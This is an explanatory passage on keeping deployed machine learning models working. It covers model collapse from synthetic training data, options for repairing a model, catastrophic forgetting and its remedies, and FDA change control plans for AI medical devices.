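Language models change their future training data more directly, because developers collect training text from the web and models now write some of that text. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next one on its output, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly repetitive text, an effect the researchers called model collapse. When they kept 10% of the original text in each generation, the loss of quality was small.

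Each generation of models learns from a finite sample of the previous generation's output. If an expression has a probability of one in a million and the sample has 100,000 places where it could occur, it will probably be absent. The next model is then unlikely to produce it. Errors that a model introduces also accumulate, because the next model learns them as if they were correct.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that this describes an unrealistic practice, since developers normally add new text to the old and do not throw the old away. For linear regression they compared both cases, with each generation producing as much data as the original set. The excess error, relative to the first generation, is:

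| Generation | Only the latest output kept | All earlier data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The right-hand column is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast. But also in 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues found that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

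Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that keeping the real data prevents quality from getting worse without limit, but Dohmatob and colleagues showed that a mixed dataset may still not be as good as an equally large real one. A complete collapse therefore seems unlikely for developers who keep their original text, though careless use of synthetic text can lose much of the benefit of a larger dataset. Both theories also assume that nobody selects among the model's outputs. Developers who keep only programs that pass tests or answers that match a known solution add information that the model alone did not have.

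### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on what has changed. *CARE* first attributes each confirmed failure either to the model or to the instructions, tools and software around it, then trains the model only on its own failures.

| Repair | When it works | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A recent update made things worse | The old weights, prompts and software | Cannot help if the world has changed |
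| Repairing the data | A fault has altered the inputs | The source of the fault | The model may still be wrong for the new population |
| Recalibration | The model still ranks cases well | Perhaps a few hundred labels | Cannot restore a lost ability to tell cases apart |
| Retraining | The right answers or the kinds of input have changed | Many new labels and a full set of tests | Can introduce new errors |
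| Updating during use | Conditions change fast and labels arrive quickly | Automatic checks on data and results | Bad data can change the model before anyone notices |

Rollback is usually the fastest repair; OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in about a day. Recalibration suits cases where only the threshold is wrong, as at the London screening sites. It would not have helped at the fourth hospital in the pathology study, where the network had become worse at ranking the cases.

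A retrained model can be better on average and still disappoint people who relied on the old one. If accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, the new model may have corrected 3% of cases and introduced errors in another 2%. Comparing total scores doesn't reveal these new errors, so the developer should list them and check whether they fall on one group of users.

Updating a model during use suits spam filtering, because senders change their methods constantly and users label messages within minutes. However, spammers can corrupt the updates by reporting ordinary mail as spam. Some methods need no labels, such as Tent, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It adjusts a network's normalisation layers so that its predictions on new inputs become more confident. This reduced errors on distorted images, but it can reinforce the first predictions if they are wrong.

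### Forgetting

Training on new examples can damage what a network already does well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For example, a unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both weights at 1 correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose it is then trained on a new example with the input (1, 0) and the label 3. Since x₂ is zero, the gradient changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The unit now gives the right answer for the new example, but it gives 4 for the old one.

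The weights 3 and −1 would fit both examples. Training did not find them because nothing in the new data penalised the change to the old answer. The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training set. When the old data are no longer available, for instance because of patients' privacy, developers can penalise changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, published by Kirkpatrick and colleagues in 2017, uses the loss

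L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (w_i − w_i,old)²

where F_i estimates how much the old task depends on weight i, and λ sets how strongly to protect it.

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal used either example answers or reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-weight language model new skills in mathematics, science questions and tool use. They then tested the model on unrelated tasks. When the two methods had taught a new skill equally well, reinforcement learning had damaged the old abilities much less. Forgetting increased with how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, while example answers written by someone else can move it much further.

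In a smaller experiment with a simple image network, the researchers constructed example answers that required the smallest possible change in those probabilities. Training on these answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that the size of the change matters more than the training method, although the language model experiments covered only a few tasks and modest model sizes. Either way, a developer who retrains a model should run the old tests as well as the new ones.

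### Changing an approved medical model

Repairs to medical software may need official permission. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to submit a change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making it if the change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to leave a network unchanged even when newer data would improve it.

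A law of December 2022 created an exception called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for approval, or in a later application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The FDA's guidance for software that uses AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

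- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

A plan for a network that reads retinal photographs might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a new type of camera, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed limits on a separate test set. If the new version misses either limit, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Changing the device's intended use, for example to detect a second eye disease, would normally require a new submission.
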